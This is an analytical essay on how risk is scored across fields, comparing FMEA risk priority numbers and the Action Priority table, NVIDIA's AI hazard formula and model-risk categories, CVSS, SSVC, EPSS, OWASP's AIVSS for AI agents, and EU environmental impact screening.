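Both faults arise equally often. Inspectors catch almost all of the dangerous ones, but one that escapes can kill a customer. They catch few of the annoying ones, which at worst irritate someone. Multiplication is compensatory, meaning a low rating can offset a high one, so good detection fully cancels the difference between a death and an irritation. Both faults score 240, as do sixteen other combinations of ratings.

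The scale is also much coarser than it looks, because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products. No product can have a prime factor above 7, which rules out 11, 13, 22 and 990, among many others, and no product falls between 900 and 1,000. Improving one rating by a single level can lower the product from 1,000 to 900 or from 2 to 1, so equal gaps in the product do not represent equal amounts of work or safety.

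The older occurrence scale shows how poorly the ratings reflect real quantities. According to Quality Digest, a failure with a probability of 50% or more got a 10, and one that happened at most once in 1.5 million opportunities got a 1. The probability therefore rises at least 750,000-fold from the bottom of the scale to the top, while the rating used in the multiplication rises tenfold.

Car makers knew that multiplying ratings into a risk priority number could give a lethal fault a low score. The older American manual therefore put every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 in a "legal zone" that needed attention whatever its risk priority number.

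### The Action Priority table

Until 2019, suppliers often had to prepare separate analyses for American and German customers. That year the two countries' industry bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the Verband der Automobilindustrie (VDA), published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a decision table. The engineers still give three ratings from 1 to 10, but instead of multiplying them, they look up the combination in the table to find an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low. Severity has the most influence on the priority, then occurrence, then detection.

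Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic (2021), in *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management*, reprint the full table, which covers all 1,000 combinations. It fits into a much smaller grid ("D" is the detection rating):

| Severity | Occurrence 8–10 | Occurrence 6–7 | Occurrence 4–5 | Occurrence 2–3 | Occurrence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | High | High | High; Medium if D is 1 | High if D is 7–10; Medium if 5–6; otherwise Low | Low |
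| 7–8 | High | High; Medium if D is 1 | High if D is 7–10; otherwise Medium | Medium if D is 5–10; otherwise Low | Low |
| 4–6 | High if D is 5–10; otherwise Medium | Medium; Low if D is 1 | Medium if D is 7–10; otherwise Low | Low | Low |
| 2–3 | Medium if D is 5–10; otherwise Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The dangerous fault from the earlier example (10, 8, 3) is High, and the minor annoyance (3, 8, 10) is Medium. Barsalou points out that a score of 100 can be High (10, 5, 2), Medium (2, 10, 5) or Low (5, 2, 10).

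A High rating means the team must either improve its controls or document why the current ones are good enough. For a Medium the team should do one or the other, and for a Low it may do nothing. Anackovski and colleagues stress that these ratings are priorities for action, not levels of risk. If a hazard is serious but the team has nothing useful left to do about it, the team can therefore explain this in writing without pretending that the risk is small.

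Like the handbook, SAE International's engineering standard *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021) introduced Action Priority, although Barsalou notes that it still lets users choose the old risk priority number.

The same repair can change the results of the two methods very differently. Quality Digest analyzes a case from the manufacturing engineer Shigeo Shingo, in which a drill press makes holes in a metal flange. If the worker sets the flange badly in its holder, the holes are drilled in the wrong place. The article rates this 7 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection, giving a product of 448 and a High priority. The factory then wired the holder so that the drill would not run unless the flange touched all three reference surfaces. This cost about $25 in 1980s money, and Shingo reported that mounting errors disappeared.

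The wiring improves the detection rating from 8 to 2 and cuts the product by three quarters, to 112. The Action Priority stays High because workers can still misplace flanges as often as before and now have to stop and reposition them. To reach Low, the factory would have to prevent the misplacement. Quality Digest suggests plungers that push the flange into position, which might lower the occurrence rating to 2 or 3. Engineers who want to design problems out will like this result, but the product better reflects the improvement for a manager who only wants to know whether bad parts are still reaching customers.

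### Judgments inside the cells

The table involves no arithmetic that could be misused, but the people who filled in its cells still had to decide how much good prevention or detection should offset a severe outcome. Some of their decisions are surprising. A failure that could kill, with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 3 and a detection of 4, is rated Low. A failure with a severity of 2, an occurrence of 8 and a detection of 5 is rated Medium. The table therefore ranks a frequent, barely noticeable fault above an infrequent lethal one. The old method of multiplying the three ratings would have ranked the lethal failure higher, at 120 against 80.

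One argument for the Low priority is that an occurrence rating of 2 or 3 means the factory has highly effective prevention, so the engineers may have little left to fix. But the table shows only the word "Low", without the reasoning. The new handbook also recommends that management review failures with a severity of 9 or 10 only if their priority is High or Medium. The lethal fault in this example would have fallen in the old "legal zone", but it can now pass without a manager seeing it.

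An occurrence rating of 1 has an even stronger effect, making the priority Low for every severity and detection rating, even for a lethal failure that no inspection could find. Quality Digest defends this on the grounds that a 1 means the cause cannot physically produce the failure, as when two parts are shaped so that they can't be fitted backwards. That is sound if the engineers are right, but if they have overlooked a way for the parts to fail, the priority stays Low however severe or hard to detect the failure is.

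The table can also flag problems that the factory has already solved. A detection rating of 1 is supposed to mean that the failure cannot happen or that the checks have been shown to catch it. Yet even with that rating, a failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 4 to 7 is still rated Medium or High, and so goes to management.

The table also loses much of the detail in the teams' ratings. It groups severity into five bands, so a failure rated 4 gets the same priority as one rated 6. But with an occurrence of 6 and a detection of 7, raising severity from 6 to 7 changes the priority from Medium to High. About a third of all combinations are High, so a team may have sixty High failures and the budget to fix only twenty, and it then needs another way to choose among them. The risk priority number did rank such failures, though poorly.

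Tables are also easy to copy wrongly, and a wrong word in a table is harder to notice than a mistake in a multiplication. Anackovski and colleagues print Low for failures with a severity of 2 or 3, an occurrence of 8 to 10 and a detection of 5 or more, which would make the minor annoyance Low. Barsalou gives Medium for these failures and adds that a Low can never have a product above 210. But his table gives High for a severity of 7 or 8, an occurrence of 6 or 7 and a detection of 1, where Anackovski and colleagues give Medium. The original table, divided into its bands, has 22 High, 16 Medium and 62 Low cells, and this count works only if both disputed entries are Medium.

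Barsalou tested whether the new method would save work. He generated 10,000 combinations in which each rating from 1 to 10 was equally common, then compared the table with a rule of acting whenever the ratings multiplied to 100 or more.

| Rule | Failures needing action, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Product of 100 or more | 5,141 |
| High only | 3,199 |
| High and Medium | About 5,250 |

Acting only on failures rated High would mean 38% fewer actions, but a higher threshold would also have reduced the number. Of the simulated failures, 249 were rated High despite a product below 100, and 625 were rated Low despite a product of 100 or more. Real factories do not produce every rating equally often, as Barsalou acknowledges. The simulation compares the two rules but contains no actual failures, so it cannot show which rule would have prevented more of them.

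A commenter under the Quality Digest article rejects the whole handbook. He argues that it confuses FMEA with another technique, the fault tree, and that its method takes longer than the American one and is hard to do in a spreadsheet. He also suggests that German companies' investment in specialised software shaped the method. These complaints concern the steps before the ratings, so they would apply even if every cell in the table were right.

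### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

NVIDIA, the chip company, also develops AI models, and it rates their hazards by multiplication. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists its method among twelve published safety policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, define risk as likelihood times severity times observability, and then break the last two into parts:

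Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The published point values are:

| Factor | Lowest rating | Ratings between | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability: 1 | Low: 2; medium: 3 | High probability: 4 |
| Duration | Transient: 0.5 | Intermittent: 1 | Permanent: 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative: 0.5 | Rapid: 1 | Instantaneous: 2 |
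| Detectability | Easily detectable: 0.5 | Hard to detect: 1 | Latent faults: 2 |
| Predictability | Localized: 0.5 | Uniform: 1 | Random: 2 |

Scores range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4). As with the risk priority number, most values in between cannot occur. The formula has 36 possible results, and only four of them (36, 40, 48 and 64) are above 32.

Simkin and colleagues use scores to make very different hazards, such as a privacy breach and a biased answer, "directly comparable" so that NVIDIA's engineers can make informed trade-offs. They write that the relative level of risk across models and types of risk is far more useful than the exact size of each risk, which offers little insight because people perceive risk differently. They do not claim that the scores measure real amounts of harm.

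This modest aim depends entirely on the order of the scores, and multiplying ordinal ratings can produce the wrong order. The following calculations, which do not appear in NVIDIA's document, apply its formula to its published point values.

A permanent harm that builds up gradually gets a severity factor of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, the same as a transient harm that strikes instantly (0.5 + 2). A hiring model that slowly shuts someone out of a profession for good therefore gets the same severity factor as a chatbot that suddenly goes offline for ten seconds. An intermittent harm that strikes instantly gets 1 + 2 = 3, so it is rated as more severe than the gradual, permanent harm.

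The formula can express permanence, which bears on reversibility, but it has no factor for breadth or depth. A leak of one person's medical record gets the same score as a leak of a million people's if the two are equally likely, lasting, sudden and hard to detect. Under the same conditions, a permanently misspelled name in an archive scores the same as permanent blindness. NVIDIA lists the word "localized" under predictability, not as a measure of how many people are affected. The document defines severity as impact, but its points measure only how long a harm lasts and how fast it arrives. FMEA has many faults, but its severity rating does distinguish an annoyance from a death.

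The hazards that NVIDIA lists for frontier models, meaning models more capable than any now in existence, include discrimination "at scale" and help with weapons of mass destruction. The missing dimensions matter most for these hazards. Suppose a model is very unlikely to help someone carry out a poison attack, but the harm if it did would be permanent, instantaneous, latent and random. Suppose also that a chatbot often drops out for a few seconds at unpredictable moments, which is easy to notice.

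| Hazard | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a poison attack | 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) | 16 |
| Brief chatbot outages | 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) | 25 |

The poison attack has the worst possible rating on everything except frequency, yet it scores only 16, the maximum for any hazard with a very low probability. An engineer who worked down the list would fix the outages first. Presumably nobody at NVIDIA would knowingly make that choice, so the score is not helping them compare hazards.

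In the formula's favour, engineers can change its factors. Blocking harmful prompts makes a hazard less frequent, limiting how many requests a user can make slows its onset, and marking AI-generated text makes it easier to detect. NVIDIA judges each safeguard by its effect on these factors. A company that releases a model for others to build on may also not know how many people will use it or for what, which makes breadth and depth hard to rate. The formula could work reasonably well as a checklist for reducing a single hazard, but it is much less suitable for ranking a privacy breach against a bioweapon, which is closer to the purpose NVIDIA gives.

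### A score that the formula cannot produce

The document includes a template showing how a team might record its analysis. The hazard in the template is disinformation from an adversarial prompt, with an initial score of 49. NVIDIA's formula cannot produce that score. It multiplies the frequency by two sums, each of which must be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. If the frequency is 4, the sums would have to multiply to 12.25, which no pair does. If it is 3 or less, they would have to multiply to more than 16, their maximum product. The nearest possible scores on either side are 48 and 64.

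The template then lists three safeguards, which reduce likelihood, slow the onset and improve detectability, and gives a residual score of 5. The formula can produce a 5, but these safeguards could not bring a starting score of 64 below 6.25, because they leave duration and predictability unchanged. A starting score of 48 could fall to 5 only if the frequency dropped from "high probability" to "very low probability" and other ratings also improved, so blocking toxic prompts would have to stop nearly all of the disinformation.

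The template shows only the totals, 49 and 5, without the five ratings behind each. If a completed form used this format, a reader could not recompute the score or tell whether the team had rated the hazard oddly, added incorrectly or used a different scale. The totals in the template may only be placeholders, and an error there does no harm.

### Taking the highest of three ratings

The scored analysis is the second of NVIDIA's two assessments. During the design phase, a preliminary assessment places each model in a category from MR1 to MR5 ("MR" stands for model risk) by a completely different rule. It rates the intended use, the capabilities and the level of autonomy, each on levels from 1 to 5, and takes the highest. NVIDIA's published examples make it possible to work out the category of a simple object-detection model in three settings:

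| Setting | Use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors stock in a shop, with no power to act | 1 | 1 | 1 | MR1 |
| Identifies instruments during surgery, with no power to act | 3 | 1 | 1 | MR3 |
| Monitors a shop and acts without anyone's approval | 1 | 1 | 5 | MR5 |

Under this rule, simple capabilities and a harmless setting do not cancel the danger of full autonomy. Ordinary safeguards do not lower the category either. For example, the perception module of a self-driving vehicle stays at MR3 even if its perception is perfect. Restricting a model's use can lower its category. In NVIDIA's example, a model drops from MR5 to MR4 after the company tests it under well-defined conditions and uses technical controls to prevent anyone from using it outside them.

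A model's category determines what documentation and approval it needs. For MR1 and MR2, engineers document the test results. For MR3, they also document the safeguards and review them periodically. MR4 and MR5 both require the detailed assessment, but a business unit leader must approve an MR4 model, while an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve an MR5 model. The document does not attach any such requirements to the scores between 1 and 64. A frontier model is MR5, so it would go to the committee even if its safeguards had reduced every hazard's score to 5.

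Taking the maximum treats the three scales as equivalent, which puts an autonomous shop camera above a surgical tool. It also ignores accumulation, so a healthcare model with three 3s gets the same category as one with a 3 and two 1s. Simkin and colleagues admit that such a simple method has problems with reliability, but they consider it a better guide to risk than the amount of computing power behind a model. A crude method is good enough for deciding who must look at a product, because a rating that is too high only leads to an extra meeting.

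In 2025 the frontier category was mostly hypothetical because NVIDIA said it was not developing frontier models. In December 2026 it announced Nemotron 4 Super, a model due in 2027, and claimed "frontier accuracy" for it on some tasks (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*). The same month it released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and safeguards that includes a list of risks it wrote with Microsoft (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, 2026). *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) had presented the two companies' joint work on those risks in October. No later edition appears to have replaced the 2025 assessment's formula. If NVIDIA classes Nemotron 4 Super as a frontier model, its rules will require both the multiplied scores and the committee's approval.

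## Software vulnerabilities: a severity score and a decision tree

Car makers replaced a formula with the Action Priority table, but computer security still uses both a formula and a decision tree. The formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation, maintains CVSS, and security teams use the scores to help decide what to patch first. The decision tree is the main alternative, and its result is an action rather than a score.

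### Eight answers and a formula

In version 3.1, the subject of most research on the system, an assessor answers eight questions about a flaw. One example is a 2009 flaw in Adobe Acrobat that let an attacker take over a computer once its user opened a malformed PDF. The specification from FIRST assigns a number to each answer:

| Question | Answer for the Acrobat flaw | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the attack come from? | Local (a file on the computer) | 0.55 |
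| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | 0.85 |
| Must a user do something? | Yes, open the file | 0.62 |
| Does the damage spread beyond the flawed component ("scope")? | No | Selects the formula |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much integrity is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much availability is lost? | High | 0.56 |

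The first four numbers measure how easy the attack is. Multiplying them together and then by 8.22 gives 1.83. The last three measure the damage. They combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915, which is multiplied by 6.42 to give 5.87. The two results add up to slightly more than 7.70, which rounds up to 7.8. This score is rated High, which covers 7.0 to 8.9. Critical starts at 9.0.

The eight answers have 2,592 possible combinations, but there are only 101 possible scores, so readers can't tell from a score of 7.8 how the assessor answered. However, assessors normally publish the answers next to the score as a short string of letters, so anyone can redo the calculation.

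None of the questions covers reversibility or breadth, such as how many people use the software. The last three cover depth, but only as damage to data and computers. A flaw that stops a heart monitor can therefore get the same score as one that stops a printer.

### Ranks treated as quantities

*Towards Improving CVSS*, a 2018 white paper by Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, made two main objections. One is that the formula does arithmetic on ordinal answers such as "none", "low" and "high" without justification. Its constants have two decimal places, such as 0.56 for a high loss of confidentiality and 0.22 for a low one, but nobody measured these values.

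Changing one constant can also reverse the ranking of two flaws. Suppose a second flaw lets anyone on the internet attack without a user's help, but causes only low losses of all three kinds. It scores 7.3, below the Acrobat flaw's 7.8. If "low" were worth 0.28, exactly half of "high", the second flaw would score 8.0 and the Acrobat flaw would still score 7.8.

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a later study by Mell, Spring and colleagues, partly answers this objection. It tested whether the formula matches the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. In the 2022 draft, the formula's scores differed from the closest expert consensus by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The formula therefore summarizes these experts' judgment well, though this doesn't show that their judgment predicts harm.

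The white paper also criticises organisations for treating severity as if it were risk. The basic CVSS score describes how bad a flaw is in general. It leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and what the affected computer does, though optional extra scores can take both into account. FIRST itself warns against using CVSS to measure risk, but many people do. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that 56% used CVSS in risk assessment and 59% used it to set priorities, but only 55% used the optional scores at work.

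The basic CVSS score is a weak tool for setting priorities, even when people understand it. About 15% of published vulnerabilities are rated Critical and another 40% High, according to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, a guide for practitioners. A team that decides to fix everything rated High or above therefore still has to fix more than half of its list. In fairness to the designers, Jerry Gamblin, a vulnerability researcher at Cisco, told the security news site CyberScoop that most complaints come from treating CVSS as "a complete solution" when it should be one tool among several.

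### Version 4.0

FIRST changed the method in version 4.0, released in 2023. Its designers sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 groups of similar severity. Experts compared examples from different groups, and the designers used these comparisons to rank the groups by severity. Experts then decided where the Low, Medium, High and Critical bands should begin. Finally, the designers spread the groups over the scores in each band and added small adjustments for differences within a group.

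This answers much of the first objection, because the ranking of the groups now comes from expert comparisons rather than from multiplying ranks. The method is close to a decision table with 270 cells. CERT/CC, a security team at the Software Engineering Institute, has published it as a set of decision tables that give the severity band without a number.

The scores still show little more than rank order, because the gap between two scores depends partly on how many groups the designers had to fit into a band. The ranking is also only as accurate as the experts' comparisons.

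The second objection mostly still applies. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 specification states that the basic score reflects worst-case assumptions about threats and the user's environment unless someone supplies better information. A new label, CVSS-B, marks scores that lack this information. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from CVSS SIG, the group that maintains the standard, urges organisations to add the missing information. A company that ranks vulnerabilities by the basic score alone will still confuse severity with risk, though the label makes the mistake easier to notice.

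### Do assessors agree?

A formula gives consistent scores only if people answer its questions consistently. Wunder and colleagues first asked experienced users which questions cause arguments. They then asked 196 participants, who had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years, to each score four common flaws using version 3.1.

| Question | Flaw | Official answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
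| Where does the attack come from? | Google Chrome | Network | About 70% |
| Where does the attack come from? | Adobe Acrobat | Local | About 60% |
| Must a user do something? | Malicious link | Yes | 76% |
| Must a user do something? | Malicious code stored on a website | Yes | 58% |

Participants did worst on the scope question. For each of the five flaws tested, about 60% answered that the damage would not spread and 40% that it would. The official answer was that it would spread for two of the flaws and would not for the other three, so people's answers depended almost not at all on which flaw they were rating. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to getting "10 coin tosses". Version 4.0 replaced the question with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems.

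For the Acrobat flaw, changing only the two disputed answers moves the score by almost two points:

| | Damage does not spread | Damage spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Local attack | 7.8 (High) | 8.6 (High) |
| Network attack | 8.8 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their four flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity rating of at least one. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed, including 12 of the 27 for Acrobat. So a large part of the inconsistency comes from people rating the same flaw differently at different times, rather than from disagreement between people.

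Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how many of the participants' answers matched the official ones. Participants who used the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read them. One participant had already judged the severity to be low, and admitted choosing "physical" as the attack route because it was the only way to get a score that matched that judgment.

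These results probably exaggerate the everyday problem, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked questions that cause trouble, and because in practice coworkers often check each other's scores. But an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which used mostly randomly chosen flaws and an older version of CVSS, also found substantial disagreement. In 38% of its ratings, participants chose a different severity level from the one in the US National Vulnerability Database.

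Two different severity scores for the same vulnerability can both be correct if nobody has specified which attack the score describes. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) asked organisations that publish scores why theirs differ from other sources. One organisation had scored a flaw that attackers could exploit in two ways, one difficult and one easy, with different effects. It scored only the more damaging one, while others might combine the two.

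### A tree that ends in an action

Spring and several co-authors from the white paper later proposed a replacement for CVSS, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder et al., 2021) argues that people managing vulnerabilities need decisions, and that "decisions are not numbers". Some numbers convert easily into decisions. A child's temperature of 40.5°C, for example, means going to hospital. CVSS scores convert less easily because FIRST designed them to be accurate only to within half a point. By the paper's estimate, a flaw that scores 8.9 is therefore 60% High and 40% Critical.

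In SSVC, an analyst answers a few questions, called decision points, in words and follows the matching branches of a tree until they reach an action. The same tree can be written as a decision table, typically with 30 to 100 rows. Different groups use different trees, because a company that writes patches faces different decisions from a hospital that installs them.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has its own tree with four decision points. Analysts decide whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control. The last decision point, "mission and well-being", is high if the organisation can't do its essential work without the affected system, or if an attack could do irreversible harm to the public. Unlike CVSS, the tree takes reversibility into account.

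The decision tree has four outcomes. "Track" means patching on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and patching sooner than usual. "Act" means involving senior leaders and patching as soon as possible.

The Acrobat flaw gives total control, and it is hard to automate fully because a person must open the file. That leaves two decision points:

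| Exploitation | Mission and well-being: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Track | Track | Track* |
| Public exploit code | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active attacks | Track | Attend | Act |

Attackers were already using the flaw in early 2009, so the bottom row applies. The flaw would have the same CVSS base score, 7.8, on a spare laptop in a shop and on a computer that runs a hospital's emergency department. The laptop could wait for the next regular update, but the hospital computer would need a patch immediately.

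CISA also publishes its answers to the first three decision points for many new vulnerabilities. Each organisation must answer the fourth itself, because only it knows what the affected computer does.

Nobody has shown that analysts agree more often on a tree than on a score. Spring and colleagues ran a pilot test, but they present it as much to show how to test usability as to report results, and they describe their trees as hypotheses that still need testing. Analysts using the tree can also disagree about the Acrobat flaw. One might count the attack as automatable because a spam campaign automates everything except the final click. The bottom row would then become Attend, Act and Act, so even the shop's laptop would get an early patch.

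Like the Action Priority table, a decision tree does not rank items within a category. A bank with 500 flaws rated "Attend" and enough staff to fix 50 this week needs another way to choose which 50 to fix.

The branches also contain value judgments. In CISA's tree, no flaw reaches "Act" until attackers are exploiting it, even if exploit code is public and an attack could kill people. This reserves the most urgent response for attacks that are already happening, but that response sometimes comes too late for the first victims. CVSS contains similar judgments, but readers can find and dispute them much more easily in a table than in a constant like 6.42.

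### A number that can be wrong

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Probability is a ratio scale, and people can check the estimates against events. If the model gives 1,000 vulnerabilities a probability of 2% each, attackers should exploit about 20 of them within the 30 days. If they exploit 200, its estimates were too low. People can't check the Acrobat flaw's severity score of 7.8 against events in this way.

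The EPSS probability covers attacks seen anywhere, not attacks on a particular company, and it doesn't measure their consequences. EPSS could help the bank choose among its 500 "Attend" flaws by showing which are most likely to be used by attackers soon. A company that can estimate its losses from an attack could also multiply them by a probability adjusted for its own situation. Multiplying EPSS by a CVSS score is less sound, because it combines a probability with a rank.

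### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, has built the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a CVSS-based score for AI agents. AIVSS was at version 0.8 in mid-2026, according to the security company Spektion. OWASP reasons that an agent can make an ordinary flaw much worse. If an attacker tampers with a reporting tool's database query, the tool might reveal some data, but an agent with the same flaw might also interpret the data and email it to a competitor.

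An assessor starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and then rates the agent on ten factors, including whether it acts without human approval, what tools it can use and whether it remembers earlier sessions. Each factor gets 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is full. The formula is:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists (the default) and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards (the default), 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

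One of OWASP's examples is a water treatment agent that receives false readings and shuts off a city's supply. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9 and the agent's factors total 7.5. The uplift is therefore 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26, and the final score is 9.2. Other examples use the same method:

| Scenario | CVSS score | Factor total | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee corrupts a PR agent's database, and it leaks company data | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
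| False readings make an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| One message causes failures in a chain of agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| A criminal uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| An attacker takes over the agent that directs all the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |

AIVSS scores the extortion of one executive slightly higher than a city losing its water. This order comes from CVSS, which counts the water failure as a loss of integrity and availability in one system and doesn't count the people who depend on it.

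OWASP acknowledges that its scores are ordinal. It tells users not to average them and to treat scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal. This is good advice, but the formula that produces the scores still adds and multiplies ordinal ratings. A partial rating counts as 0.5, so an agent with partial ratings on all ten factors totals 5, while one with full ratings on four factors and none on the rest totals 4. If a partial rating counted as 0.3, the first agent would total 3 and rank below the second. The total also gives every factor equal weight, so taking instructions in ordinary language counts as much as acting without human approval.

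The formula also compresses the range of scores. The CVSS scores in the table run from 5.8 to 9.4, but the final scores run only from 8.9 to 10.0, and four of the five are Critical. For an agent with full ratings on all ten factors, the default settings give 9.7 plus 3% of the CVSS score, so a trivial flaw and a devastating one differ by at most 0.3 points. OWASP explains that a large uplift means the agent is the main problem, so the company should restrict the agent's powers instead of concentrating on the patch. That is sensible, but a reader needs the CVSS score and the factor ratings to tell whether the agent is the main problem, and OWASP makes recording them optional.

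Strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, so no flaw in a well-protected agent can score above 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor", yet a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 can end up well below 9.4. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments.

OWASP is also working on an SSVC decision tree for AI agents, which it intends people to use alongside the score.

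## Environmental decisions: extent, persistence and reversibility

CVSS doesn't measure whether damage can be undone, and NVIDIA's formula accounts for this only by rating how long a harm lasts. Environmental regulators have had to consider reversibility more directly because they deal with permanent losses, such as the extinction of a species.

The main tool for environmental decisions is the environmental impact assessment, a study of what a proposed project, such as a quarry or a motorway, would do to its surroundings. The developer prepares it, and a public authority considers it before deciding whether to permit the project. In the EU, the rules come from *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), amended in 2014. Some large projects always need an assessment. Others need one only if they are likely to have "significant" effects on the environment, and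 deciding this is called screening.

### Eight criteria and one verdict

Annex III of the European Union directive, *Selection Criteria Referred to in Article 4(3)*, lists eight features of a project's potential impact for authorities to consider, along with the project's type and location. The questions in the table apply these features to an imaginary quarry that would pump groundwater from beside a wetland.

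| Feature of the impact | Question about the quarry |
|---|---|
| Magnitude and spatial extent | How much of the wetland would dry out, and how many people live nearby? |
| Nature | Is the problem lost water, dust or noise? |
| Transboundary nature | Does the groundwater also feed a river in another country? |
| Intensity and complexity | Would the water fall by a centimetre or a metre, and what else would change as a result? |
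| Probability | How likely is the water level to fall at all? |
| Onset, duration, frequency and reversibility | When would the drying start, how long would it last, how often would it happen, and would the wetland recover? |
| Cumulation with other projects | Do two other quarries already pump from the same groundwater? |
| Possibility of reducing the impact | Could the operator return the water after using it? |

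Extent corresponds roughly to breadth and intensity to depth. Duration and reversibility are separate judgments. Construction noise may last three years but stop when the builders leave, while felling an ancient wood takes a week and nobody can replace it within a lifetime. CVSS and the risk priority number omit cumulation, since they rate one fault at a time. Three quarries might each do little harm alone but together drain a wetland.

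The annex gives no scales, weights or formula for combining these features into a decision. The European Union lets member states set thresholds, examine projects case by case, or do both. A threshold might require an assessment for every quarry above a certain size. Such a rule is easy to apply and check, but it reduces the whole profile to one dimension. Ireland set thresholds based only on size for projects such as planting forests and extracting peat, and in 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it. The court held that even a small project can have significant effects if its location is sensitive enough (European Union, *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects*, 2022). Size thresholds also allow a developer to split a large project into several small ones that each avoid assessment.

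When a project needs a full assessment, the consultants who write it have to judge how significant each effect is. They often use a grid, much like a risk matrix, that combines the magnitude of the change with the sensitivity of whatever it affects. A small fall in the water level of a protected wetland and a large fall in an ordinary ditch might both be rated "moderate". Duration and reversibility usually go into the magnitude rating, so a reader who sees only "moderate" can't tell whether the effect is permanent.

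A project can still go ahead if its effects are judged "significant". At the screening stage, that judgment leads to a full assessment, and at the permission stage the authority must take the effects into account but may still approve the project. Wrongly judging an effect significant at screening therefore makes the developer spend time and money on an unnecessary assessment, but missing a significant effect can mean that nobody studies it before construction starts.

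There is little evidence on how consistently authorities reach these verdicts. When the European Commission proposed changes to the directive in 2012, it identified three problem areas: the screening procedure, the quality and analysis of the assessments, and the risk of inconsistencies within the process and with other laws. It proposed revising the criteria in Annex III and specifying what a screening decision must contain and how authorities must justify it. Since the 2014 amendment, authorities have had to give the main reasons for their decision with reference to the criteria, whether or not they require an assessment.

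The Commission found that officials saw a problem, but its findings don't measure how often two authorities would disagree about the same project. Wunder and colleagues could measure this kind of disagreement for CVSS by giving the same flaws to many assessors. Written reasons make a verdict easier to challenge. For example, a neighbour can object that the authority ignored the other two quarries. But two authorities can give clear reasons and still disagree, because the annex has no rule for weighing a permanent effect on a small area against a temporary effect on a large one.

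### From a risk profile to a type of policy

The German Advisory Council on Global Change, known by its German initials WBGU, took a different approach to the same kind of profile. WBGU's *World in Transition* (1998) first sorts global risks into classes and then assigns suitable strategies and tools to each class. Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn developed the scheme further in a 2002 paper, which uses nine criteria:

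- extent of damage
- probability of occurrence
- incertitude, or how uncertain the estimates of damage and probability are
- ubiquity, or how widely the damage spreads geographically
- persistency, or how long the damage lasts
- reversibility
- delay effect, or how much time passes between the cause and the damage
- violation of equity, or how unfairly the risks and benefits fall on different people
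- potential of mobilisation, or how likely the risk is to cause public conflict

Many risks rate low on all of these dimensions, and ordinary regulation is enough for them. The others fall into six classes named after figures and stories from antiquity. One is the sword of Damocles, which hung by a single hair above a courtier's head. Another is the Cyclops, who had only one eye and stands for a risk of which people can see only one side.

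| Class | Typical profile | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Enormous damage, very low probability | A nuclear power accident | Reduce the possible damage and prepare for emergencies |
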